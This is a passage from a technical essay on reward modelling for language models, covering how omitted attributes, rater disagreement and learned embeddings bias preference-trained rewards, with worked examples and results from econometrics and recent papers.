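In the HH-RLHF experiment, weighting would be straightforward at a ρ of 0.9. Giving matched examples a weight of 1/0.9 and mismatched ones a weight of 10 would balance the two kinds. The estimates would be less precise, because 30,000 comparisons with these weights carry about as much information as 10,800 with equal weights. At a ρ of 1.0, weighting can't balance the two kinds because there are no mismatched examples.

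In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address a related problem with feedback such as clicks and copied text. Some responses are more likely than others to draw any feedback, so a lack of clicks doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked the response. They use a statistical model to sort examples into four hidden groups, then use those groups to correct the training objective. They report more accurate reward models, but the correction depends on how well the statistical model sorts the examples.

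None of these corrections would help in the hidden-accuracy world, where raters dislike length but longer answers tend to be more accurate. Weighting the comparisons to remove this correlation would require a record of each answer's accuracy. The pet data would be just as ambiguous without any information about the choosers. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when the options people are offered depend on their tastes, any pattern of choice probabilities can arise, even if nobody's preferences depend on which options they are offered.

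### Editing one attribute at a time

Developers can also create the comparisons they lack. The most useful comparisons for separating the weights on two attributes are those in which one response is better on one attribute and worse on the other, but these are rare when the attributes are strongly correlated. If the differences in the two attributes are normally distributed with correlation r, they have opposite signs in a share ½ − arcsin(r)/π of pairs, which is 50% when r is 0 and 14% when r is 0.9.

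Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated raters who weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4, then trained reward models on the text and the raters' choices. As the correlation between the two attributes in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on pairs where the attributes conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

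Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, generate extra comparisons by editing responses. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to the question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites the worse answer in a pair to improve one of these attributes, or the better answer to spoil one, and tries to leave everything else alone. The version that is better on that attribute counts as the winner.
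3. The developer attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant any more, so differences in length or style should not earn a higher score.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.
5. The final reward model trains on the original and new pairs together. Pairs with a winner use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie with a score gap of Δ, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is lowest when the gap is zero.

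The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. All three methods train a Bradley-Terry reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from the same 9-billion-parameter language model. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, and reWordBench repeats such tests after changes that should not matter, like paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

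| Accuracy | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Crome does best on both benchmarks overall, although RRM does better on difficult chat. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, where the old correlations still apply, Crome has no advantage. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses to a prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary model's pick 22%, with ties in the rest.

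### Labels without raters

A language model decided which attributes mattered and made the edits, and the direction of each edit determined the label without any person judging the pair. The labels therefore can't measure how much raters care about an attribute. Correcting a dangerous dose and tidying up a clumsy sentence both produce a winner and a loser, and the label doesn't indicate which improvement is more important.

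Whether such pairs can make up for an omitted attribute depends on the editor's information and what the learner can represent. An editor with accurate information about the Suez Canal's history can replace 1869 with 1859 and label the original as better. A reward model that takes the whole text as input could learn from this pair, but one that takes only the word count could not. In the pharmacy example, an editor without the time and place can't determine which version is true, so it can't label the pair correctly.

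A language model may also overlook an error it could have found. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example in which a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model calls both factually correct and picks one for its better structure. The human rater also prefers that answer, but because the other contains historical errors. Two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave flawed explanations like this for 26% and 34% of their correct picks, respectively.

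Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the quality of the editor clearly affects Crome. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, using a version of the reward model that compares two responses directly. Crome still worked, as they emphasise, but its lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank by more than half, from 8.0 points to 3.2.

### A template as an instrument

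With an instrument, the weights would come from raters' own judgements. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, May 2026) proposes this for reward models. The estimate is the same ratio of covariances as for car prices.

Fokoué wants to estimate the effect of a response's true quality on raters' preferences, so his instrument must influence those preferences only through quality. His randomly assigned templates don't meet this condition. A template changes the format by design, and if it leaves the content alone, as he intends, it can affect raters' choices only through format. The templates could be an instrument for format, which would help a developer learn how much raters value bullet points, but they could not isolate the value of good content.

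The four demonstrations in his paper all use simulated data, and none uses an instrument. In the one about reward models, raters care only about content, but a hidden cause makes responses both better and longer. The learner has a noisy measure of content. An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although the true weight is zero.

His correction, double machine learning, first subtracts from both the ratings and the content measure whatever length can predict. In a linear simulation like this one, that step gives content the same weight as the ordinary regression does. Length appears to get no weight because the final reward leaves it out, so the method would also give it no weight if raters disliked long responses.

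### What else an edit changes

Tomlinson and colleagues note that instruments are hard to find in choice data. Developers can create one for length by tossing a coin to decide whether to pad a finished answer. The coin toss affects length, but it is a valid instrument only if padding changes nothing else raters care about.

*RATE* gives an example of an edit that fails this condition. Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model favoured film reviews that began with a vowel, which it had no reason to do. They put typos into 30% of the words in the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a language model to rewrite each one so that it didn't. The language model also corrected the typos. In one case, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

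Their solution is to rewrite the review again so that it starts with a vowel once more. This version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, since neither contains typos. The method relies on two assumptions:

- Unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite.
- Their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the attribute under study.

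When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested.

RATE measures reward models, but a developer could show the same pairs of rewrites to human raters. For length, however, it is doubtful that a rewrite has the same side effects in both directions, because lengthening an answer adds claims and shortening it removes them. Suppose any rewrite improves the style by an amount worth 0.6 to raters, and adding a hundred words also introduces a doubtful claim that lowers accuracy by 0.1 units. With the usual weights of −0.5 on length and 2 on accuracy, raters would score the longer version −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.1 relative to the original. If shortening it again removes the doubtful claim but keeps the better style, comparing the two rewrites gives −0.7 instead of the correct −0.5, because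 the second rewrite removes the error due to style but not the one due to accuracy.

The instruction to add a hundred words is also ambiguous. An editor could repeat the main point, add an example or describe the history of the subject, and raters may react differently to each. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this criticism of experiments that change one detail of a prompt and attribute any change in a model's output to that detail. It recommends checking whether the effect is larger than that of harmless rewording, and the same check would work here. If raters' picks shift just as much when an editor rewords an answer without changing its length, the developer can't attribute the shift to length. Using several kinds of padding would also show whether length has a single weight to estimate.

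### An experiment with edited pairs

In the hidden-accuracy world, a developer could measure the raters' weight on length as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of answers and produce two rewrites of each that differ by a hundred words. Choose at random which kind of padding to use and whether to write the long or the short version first.
2. Have experts grade the accuracy of both versions without telling them which is which. Discard the pairs in which accuracy differs.
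3. Show the remaining pairs in random order to raters who check the facts, and record new picks. The picks in the old dataset are judgements of different texts.

The two versions are equally accurate, so accuracy cancels out of the comparison, which removes both the bias and the attenuation. Raters pick the longer version 31% of the time. With 100 such pairs, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the result would be about four standard errors below 50%. That is enough to show that raters dislike length, which no number of the original comparisons could do. The estimated weight on length would be −0.5, give or take 0.26 with 100 pairs or 0.08 with 1,000.

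Raters who don't check the facts could reverse the result if they mistake padding for accuracy. Expert grading would not reveal this, because the two versions are equally accurate.

The grading also has to be precise. With a weight of 2 on accuracy, an average change in accuracy of 0.05 units biases the weight on length by 0.1. Experts can estimate the average change even if they can't reliably judge whether accuracy changed in a single pair. If the graded change varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, they would need to grade about 140 pairs to estimate the average to within 0.05. Tone, organisation and anything else that padding might alter need the same check.

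In the pharmacy example, outside experts and hired raters can't tell whether the shop is open, so the person who asked would have to compare the two versions, preferably after going there. The developer would also need to record the time and place of the question to check that the edit had not changed whether the reply was true.

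## Raters who weigh the omitted attribute differently

The person who asked about the pharmacy may need medicine tonight, while someone else who asks the same question is only curious. Both can find out whether the reply is true, but its truth matters far more to the first person. So far, every rater has placed the same weight γ on the omitted attribute. If raters weigh it differently, a learner can rank two answers in the wrong order even with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer.

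A rater's weight on accuracy, the omitted attribute, is the average weight plus a personal deviation g. When two answers differ in accuracy by Δz, the deviation adds gΔz to the rater's utility difference. A learner that doesn't know who is rating must treat this term as noise with variance var(g)Δz², which is zero for equally accurate answers and large for answers that differ a lot in accuracy. The attenuation is therefore no longer uniform, and a developer can't undo it by tuning λ.

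### A mild majority and an intense minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the mention slightly annoys the 80% of raters who have high incomes and is very useful to the rest:

| Raters | Share | Value of the mention | Pick the answer that has it |
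|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | −1 | 26.9% |
| Low income | 20% | +6 | 99.8% |
| All | 100% | +0.4 on average | 41.5% |

A Bradley-Terry learner fits the pooled 41.5% and assigns mentioning the grant a reward of −0.34, although raters gain 0.4 from the mention on average. If λ is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained chatbot is 31 times as likely to omit the grant as to mention it. If it were trained on average utility, it would be 55 times as likely to mention the grant as to omit it.

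If low-income raters needed the mention more, so that it were worth 60 to them, the average gain would be 11.2, but the pooled share would still be 41.5%, because they already pick the mention almost every time. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) derive a general version of this result for rewards that are weighted sums of attributes. If the differences in attributes are normally distributed, standard training estimates a weighted average of the raters' weights, in which each rater counts in proportion to the variance of her picks. Training therefore gives less weight to the raters who care most, since a pick with a probability of 99.8% has a variance of about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for a pick that could go either way.

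### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what standard training computes when it pools such raters. Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and the learner can give each answer any score. The learned scores then rank the answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Borda count is also a well-known voting rule. The proof rests on the shape of the Bradley-Terry loss:

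1. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Otherwise, changing its score would reduce the loss.
2. An answer's predicted number of wins rises with its score.
3. An answer with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

With two answers, this is a majority vote. With three or more, the learner can contradict both the average and the majority. In an example from the same paper, raters always pick the answer they value more:

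| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

The raters who give B only 1 all give A nothing. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, and ranking the options by average utility gives the same order. The learner still puts B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60%.

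The learned reward still preserves the order of average utility if the disagreement adds noise independently to every answer, with the same distribution. Otherwise, as Rawat points out, pooling comparisons from different people means choosing a rule for combining their preferences, and DPO uses the same rule. Borda count also gives some voters a reason to misreport their preferences, so a rater who understood the training could gain by answering strategically.

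### Predicting a range of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the learner predicts a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities. The spread of the predicted utilities represents disagreement among raters, not a shortage of data, so collecting more comparisons won't necessarily shrink it.

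To test the method on HH-RLHF, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompts no longer revealed whether helpfulness or harmlessness applied. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce something harmful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
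|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal range, judged by its mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal range, judged by its lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, judged by their mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, judged by their lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models did worse than the standard one when they scored responses by mean predicted utility. The improvement came from scoring each response cautiously, by the 1st percentile of its predicted utility. A harmful response that follows the user's instructions rates well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, so its predicted range is wide and its 1st percentile is very low. The experiment scored ready-made responses and did not train a chatbot on the new rewards.

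A developer can also use the ranges as a warning that the data mix different standards. In the normal version, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together.

Judging a response by its lowest possible rewards makes sense for jailbreaks, because the danger lies there. It would be a mistake for the Pell Grant, where the lowest rewards reflect only the majority's slight annoyance at the mention. Even if the learner knew the distribution exactly, the lowest 1% of rewards would be −1 if the chatbot mentioned the grant and 0 if it didn't, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out.

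### Why comparisons cannot settle the average

No loss function can solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations choose B over A half the time. A learner trained only on these choices must give the same ranking for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one.

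These raters choose without noise. Noise helps when one person makes the same comparison many times, because people are more consistent when they care more. But Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the average remains unidentified if each person makes a single noisy comparison. In their proof, a small minority strongly prefers one answer, and the majority mildly prefers all the others. The group sizes are set so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons, which makes it impossible to tell from the data which answer the minority wants.

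They also calculate how much utility this can cost. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and k, and her picks follow the Bradley-Terry model. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than the best average utility divided by

(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

For k = 6, the divisor is about 3. Standard reward learning has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for leaving the reference model, its divisor is at most the square of this number, or about 9. With a limit on how far the policy may move, the loss can grow exponentially in k. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in both cases by training a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same limit. This protects against the worst losses, but the average remains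 unknown.

To do better, a developer has to assume something about how tastes vary or collect something besides anonymous picks.

### Assuming a shape for tastes

Economists describe differences in taste with the mixed logit, in which each person's weights are a draw from a distribution. The probability of a pick is the usual logit formula averaged over that distribution:

P(A preferred to B) = average over γ of σ(βΔx + γΔz)

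To estimate a mixed logit, a researcher chooses a family of distributions for the weights, such as the normal, and guesses its mean and spread. A computer draws many weights from that distribution, averages the resulting probabilities and adjusts the guess until the averages fit the observed choices. McFadden and Train prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. This flexibility doesn't help distinguish the two populations that both pick B half the time, because a mixed logit can fit either one. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed family, and a researcher who assumes a normal distribution would estimate an average weight of zero.

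Estimates depend less on the assumed family when each person makes several choices, and Stata's *cmxtmixlogit* is a standard tool for such data. If each rater in the grant example compared two similar pairs, 26% would pick the mention both times, compared with only 17% if all raters were alike. With three comparisons each, unlimited data would identify the sizes of the two groups and how often each picks the mention. Measuring how strongly the minority weighs the mention would still take a lot of data, since a weight of 6 means picking it 99.8% of the time and a weight of 5 means 99.3%.

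The mixed logit also can't be fitted without z, because its random weight multiplies z. Distributional preference learning instead gives every answer its own random term. But these terms are independent, whereas utilities for answers that mention the grant are correlated because the same students like all of them. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes that when utilities are correlated in this way, a plain logit makes wrong predictions about situations not in the data. *MixDPO* (2026) brings the mixed logit into DPO by drawing the strength of preference from a distribution. Only this strength varies, so raters can differ in how strongly they respond to the learned reward but not in which attributes they care about.

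#### Symmetric tastes

Aouad and colleagues avoid estimating the distribution of tastes. Their sign estimator, published in October 2025, assumes that tastes are symmetric around the average, so that for every rater who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Of two answers, the one with the higher average utility then wins more than half of their comparisons. The learner therefore looks for scores that agree with as many of the raters' choices as possible, as in Manski's maximum score estimator.

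In the example with answers A, B and C, the sign estimator would rank A first. Tastes in that example aren't symmetric, but the majority happens to agree with the average on every pair. In the grant example, the sign estimator would fail as the standard method does, because 58.5% of picks go against the mention.

The symmetry assumption holds for a mixed logit with normally distributed weights, and under it the estimator does not need rater identities. The estimator recovers only the relative sizes of the weights, so a developer must choose the scale. For rewards that are weighted sums, its error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The exact objective is hard to optimise, so Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation.

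The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated raters. GPT-4o-mini played each one, based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and together they judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers fitted a weight vector to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. Standard training missed the direction of that average by 63 degrees, and the sign estimator missed it by 41. Standard training disagreed with the average on 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. These results are encouraging because the simulation did not force tastes to be symmetric, but 41 degrees is still a large error. A rival method that used rater identities to sort people into two groups also beat standard training, though by less, and it did worse with three or five groups.

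#### Two fixed standards

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, from May 2026, pins down the mean and spread of each answer's utility, which comparisons alone cannot do, by asking whether the answer exceeds a low standard τ₁ and a high standard τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of yes answers, and let a₁ and a₂ be the points at which Φ equals those shares. If utilities are normally distributed,

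s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (a₁ − a₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·a₁

For example, if the standards are 0 and 1, and 70% of raters place an answer above the lower standard and 40% place it above the higher one, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 1.29. Raters must also understand each standard the same way.

The grant example shows how the normal assumption affects the estimate. If the standards are half a unit below and half a unit above the answer without the grant, and each judgement has standard normal noise, about 45% of raters would place the mention above the low standard and 25% above the high one. The formula then gives a mean of −0.75, although the true average is +0.4. A third standard at 5 could expose the error, because 17% of raters would place the mention above it, while the fitted curve predicts 0.1%.

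In the paper's experiments, other reward models or language models acting as judges, rather than the raters, supplied the labels for the two standards. One version, trained on the MultiPref dataset, reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, but scored slightly lower on a second benchmark, PPE-P, at 58.2% against 59.3%. A version trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, beat Bradley-Terry on both benchmarks. The labels add the judgement of another model, which could explain much of the improvement. They are also a poor measure of how much raters disagree, because a single judge's scores don't show how opinions vary.

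### Recording more about the raters

With rater identities, a developer can estimate individual tastes without assuming how they are distributed. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each rater h the reward

r_h(y) = w_h · φ(y)

The network φ turns an answer into a list of features shared across raters, and w_h is rater h's list of weights on those features. Training learns both together. For a new person, the learner keeps φ fixed and fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression on a few of that person's choices.

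The tests used synthetic raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other picks, and after 30 it had adapted well. Fitting personal weights to features that a standard reward model had learned gave no improvement over that model. The original training data therefore has to identify who made each pick, since a network trained only on pooled picks may discard the features on which people disagree.

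Barreto and colleagues also show that, with a fixed number of raters, part of the error bound remains no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. For a given total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different rater. But one comparison is not enough to estimate a person's weights, so a developer has to compromise between having many raters and having many comparisons from each. Developers who rely on existing data often don't have this choice. According to Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, large preference datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per person.

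Personal rewards change the goal from pleasing people on average to pleasing each user. In the grant example, that would be better for everyone. But personal rewards wouldn't determine what a chatbot should do when a response affects people other than the user, as many harmful responses do. Averaging them would also require a common unit, which they lack because each person's weights are measured relative to the noise in her own picks. A rater who picks carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares little about the attributes.

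Echenique and colleagues instead keep the raters anonymous and record how long each pick takes. In their model, a rater accumulates evidence until the evidence reaches a boundary in favour of one answer. Evidence builds up faster when the utility difference is large, so people who care strongly decide sooner. If utility is measured in the usual logit units, the low-income raters would decide almost three times as fast as the high-income ones. The estimator gives each pick a weight that depends on its response time. The average of these weighted picks converges to average utility for any distribution of tastes within known limits, even with one pick per person.

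This again assumes a common unit, because every rater must have the same boundary. A cautious rater who waits for more evidence would seem to care less. The method worked on simulated data and in an experiment where people chose between payments made at different times, but standard chat datasets don't record response times.

### Bias that all raters share

All these methods address disagreement over the omitted attribute. They do not remove the bias that arises when that attribute is correlated with a represented one. Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents confounding by purpose, but it does not remove this bias either.

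In the hidden-accuracy world, every rater has a weight of −0.5 on length, and accuracy rises by 0.5 units per hundred words. Suppose the weight on accuracy now varies between raters, following a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A rater with weight γ on accuracy will seem to have a weight of −0.5 + 0.5γ on length. Before any attenuation, these apparent weights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

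A mixed logit that estimated this distribution perfectly would imply that 98% of raters like length to varying degrees, when all of them dislike it equally and differ only in how much they value accuracy. The tastes are symmetric, as the sign estimator assumes, but it would still favour the longer answer because raters pick it more often. Personal weights would be wrong for each rater. Fixed standards or response times would measure the average of 0.5 more accurately without bringing it any closer to the true value of −0.5.

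Economists therefore use both kinds of correction together. In the full car model, random weights describe how buyers differ, and the instruments correct for the link between price and hidden quality. A developer who wanted both corrections could show each rater several of the edited pairs that differ in length but not in accuracy, and record which rater made each pick.

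## Learned embeddings in place of listed attributes

Most of the learners so far have used a short list of attributes, often just length. Modern reward models instead use a large language model to convert the prompt and answer into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a final layer converts the embedding into a score. If raters care about accuracy, some combination of these numbers may come to measure it, and the same goes for tone, organisation and anything else raters notice. A developer could reasonably object that omitted attributes are a problem for an economist with a table of car specifications or a robot with three hand-written features, but not for a network this large.

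For attributes that the embedding captures well, the objection is right. If one of its numbers were the accuracy of the answer, ordinary comparisons in the hidden-accuracy world would give the raters' true weights, −0.5 on length and 2 on accuracy, without any instrument. A rough measure of accuracy helps much less. Suppose the learner has length and a noisy measure m of the difference in accuracy. Among pairs with the same difference in length, let k be the share of the variation in m that comes from accuracy, the rest being noise. The best estimate of Δz is then 0.5(1 − k)Δx + km, so a probit learner estimates a weight on length of

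(−0.5 + 2 × 0.5(1 − k)) / √(1 + 3(1 − k)) = (0.5 − k) / √(4 − 3k)

| Share k of the measure that is accuracy | Estimated weight on length (true weight −0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.35 |
| 1 | −0.5 |

The measure has to be more than half accuracy before the learner even gets the sign right.

### What a richer embedding can and cannot fix

A theorem from June 2026 separates the information that an embedding discards from a problem that no embedding can solve. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from p, the probability that a rater drawn at random prefers A to B. A model that predicted p exactly for every pair would have the lowest possible loss, and the excess loss of a reward model is its distance above that minimum. Let q be the average of p over all pairs that the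 embedding can't distinguish from this one. Then

excess loss = average of KL(p, q) + average of KL(q, σ(r(A) − r(B)))

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probabilities of a pick. The first average is the embedding loss, and the second is the agreement cost. The split is exact because the score depends only on the embedding. The reward model must therefore make the same prediction for every pair in an indistinguishable group, and q is the average of p over that group.

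In the hidden-accuracy world, the learner that represents only length predicts the right average for every difference in length. Apart from the small mismatch between probit and logit, its agreement cost is zero, so all its excess loss is embedding loss.

An agreement cost arises when no set of scores can reproduce the averages, which can happen when the pooled choices of raters who disagree form a cycle. In the paper's example, response A has one feature, B has another, and C has both. Raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

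A learner with only the first feature must give A and C the same score, although raters prefer C. B usually beats C and usually loses to A, so it wins half the time against the two together. Every average q is therefore 50%, which equal scores reproduce exactly. A learner with both features can distinguish all three responses, but each step around the loop has log-odds of log 2. The three steps add up to about 2.08, whereas score differences around a loop always add up to zero, so no scores can match all three steps. By symmetry, the best fit again gives all three responses the same score.

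| Learner's features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

(The figures are per comparison of two different responses, in natural logarithms.) The extra feature changed the kind of loss but not the amount, which Dong and colleagues call a tradeoff. But with unlimited data and a perfect fit, adding features can't increase the total loss, because a richer embedding that keeps all the old distinctions can reproduce the old scores by ignoring the new distinctions. Adding features may not reduce the total either. Even an embedding that distinguishes every response leaves the loss caused by disagreement between raters.

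The agreement cost also does not always rise as features are added. Dong and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on it rises. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, all raters had the same tastes, and no scores fitted their judgments because accuracy was missing from the features. Adding accuracy would have removed both the agreement cost and the embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues ran experiments on joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They turned the items into embeddings with small pretrained text models, varied the number of dimensions, and gave one score to each group of items that the embedding could not distinguish. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though for MT-Bench the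 researchers say only that this may be the case.

A perfect fit should not get worse with more detail, so the upturn probably comes from how they obtained the scores. In the DPO version, for instance, they kept one policy and averaged its implied rewards within each group, and those averages need not be the group's best scores. Developers don't achieve perfect fits either, so an intermediate optimum may well occur in practice. But these text models are tiny by current standards, and the results don't show where the optimum would lie for a large reward model. A developer could not easily look for it, because calculating either part of the loss requires knowing p, and one or two picks per pair are far too few to estimate p.

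Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best balance. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues alternated ten times between fitting the reward and making high-scoring responses more common, and the excess loss grew. The process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same score, partly because each round starts from the previous round's responses without being pulled back to a fixed reference model.

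### Book covers, blurbs and reviews

Economists now use embeddings too, because much of what buyers notice about a product is in its pictures and description. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (Christensen and Compiani, 2026) treats these embeddings as imperfect proxies for unmeasured attributes such as visual design.

The embeddings are imperfect proxies because the networks that produce them were trained for other purposes. An image network trained to name objects may give similar embeddings to two book covers that show a house, although buyers can see that one is a ghost story and the other a romance. Researchers then usually compress the embeddings to the few dimensions along which the products differ most, which may not be the ones buyers care about. The resulting error is tied to the product, so it recurs in every choice that involves that product, and data on more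 buyers do not average it out.

Christensen and Compiani simulated 10,000 buyers choosing among ten products and asked what share would switch to a particular product if another disappeared. The true share was about 5%. As the proxies became noisier, the usual estimate moved away from this figure and towards the prediction of the simple logit, which ignores how similar products are. Buyers' tastes for the proxies also seemed to vary less, so noise can attenuate the estimated spread of tastes as well as the average weight.

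#### Correcting the prediction

The correction changes the prediction and leaves the proxies alone:

1. Fit the choice model as usual, treating the proxies as the true attributes.
2. Work out what the proxies and the estimated tastes together imply about each product's utility. Call these numbers g. Since a proxy affects choices only through g, any error in the proxy becomes an error in g.
3. For each buyer, subtract the predicted probability of each product from what the buyer did (1 for the chosen product, 0 for the others).
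4. Add a weighted average of these prediction errors to the original estimate.

In symbols, the corrected estimate is the average over buyers of

k_i(g) + c_i · (d_i − s_i(g))

where k_i(g) is the original prediction for buyer i, d_i records the choice, s_i(g) holds the predicted probabilities, and c_i holds the weights. The weights have a simple formula, chosen so that a small error in g changes the two terms by opposite amounts, which cancel. If g were exactly right, the prediction errors would average zero and the correction would make no systematic difference.

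The cancellation works only for small errors. Formally, the error in g must shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the number of buyers. In the simulation, the correction removed almost all the bias when the proxies' correlation with the true attributes was at least 0.7. It began to fail below 0.5, though it still did better than no correction. When the proxies were perfect, the correction made the estimate slightly less precise.

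Two diagnostics help a researcher choose among proxies. The first checks whether g is close enough to the truth. It measures how strongly the data would pull g away from its estimated value if g could take values that the proxies rule out. The second checks whether the proxies have enough dimensions. It searches all possible extra attributes unrelated to the proxies and tests whether the best one would improve the fit more than chance would.

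#### Testing it on e-books

In an earlier experiment, 9,265 people chose one of ten e-books at randomised prices, then chose again after their first choice was removed. To check the corrected predictions, Christensen and Compiani fitted their models to the first choices only and predicted which book most people would switch to when each one was removed. A random guess would be right 11% of the time.

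With embeddings of the books' reviews, the usual method identified 40% of these closest substitutes, and the correction raised this to 60–70%, depending on the text model. The dimension test rejected three of the 16 combinations of data and model. In 11 of the remaining 13, the corrected predictions were at least as good as the originals. The combination that did best on the closeness test reached 70%. The results are encouraging for real choices, where the model's other assumptions probably don't hold exactly. However, there were only ten books, so the gain from 40% to 70% is a difference of three books.

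The correction would be hard to use on a reward model. To detect errors in g, it needs many people to choose among the same few products, but in most preference datasets almost every comparison contains new responses. It also cannot predict the effect of changing an unmeasured attribute. Christensen and Compiani exclude such predictions because these attributes have no natural scale, but a developer needs them, for example to know how much better an answer would be with the right date. The diagnostics look more useful. A developer could have several hundred raters judge the same few dozen responses, then use the tests to compare embeddings.

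Embeddings don't replace instruments, either. When prices are not random, Christensen and Compiani keep a separate term for hidden quality in the model and still need an instrument for price.

### Attributes inferred from shopping baskets

An older approach uses no description of the products. *Estimating Very Large Demand Systems* (Lanier, Large and Quah, 2022) gives each product a short list of unknown attributes and estimates them from what people buy. The attributes are the same for everyone, but each consumer has their own weights.

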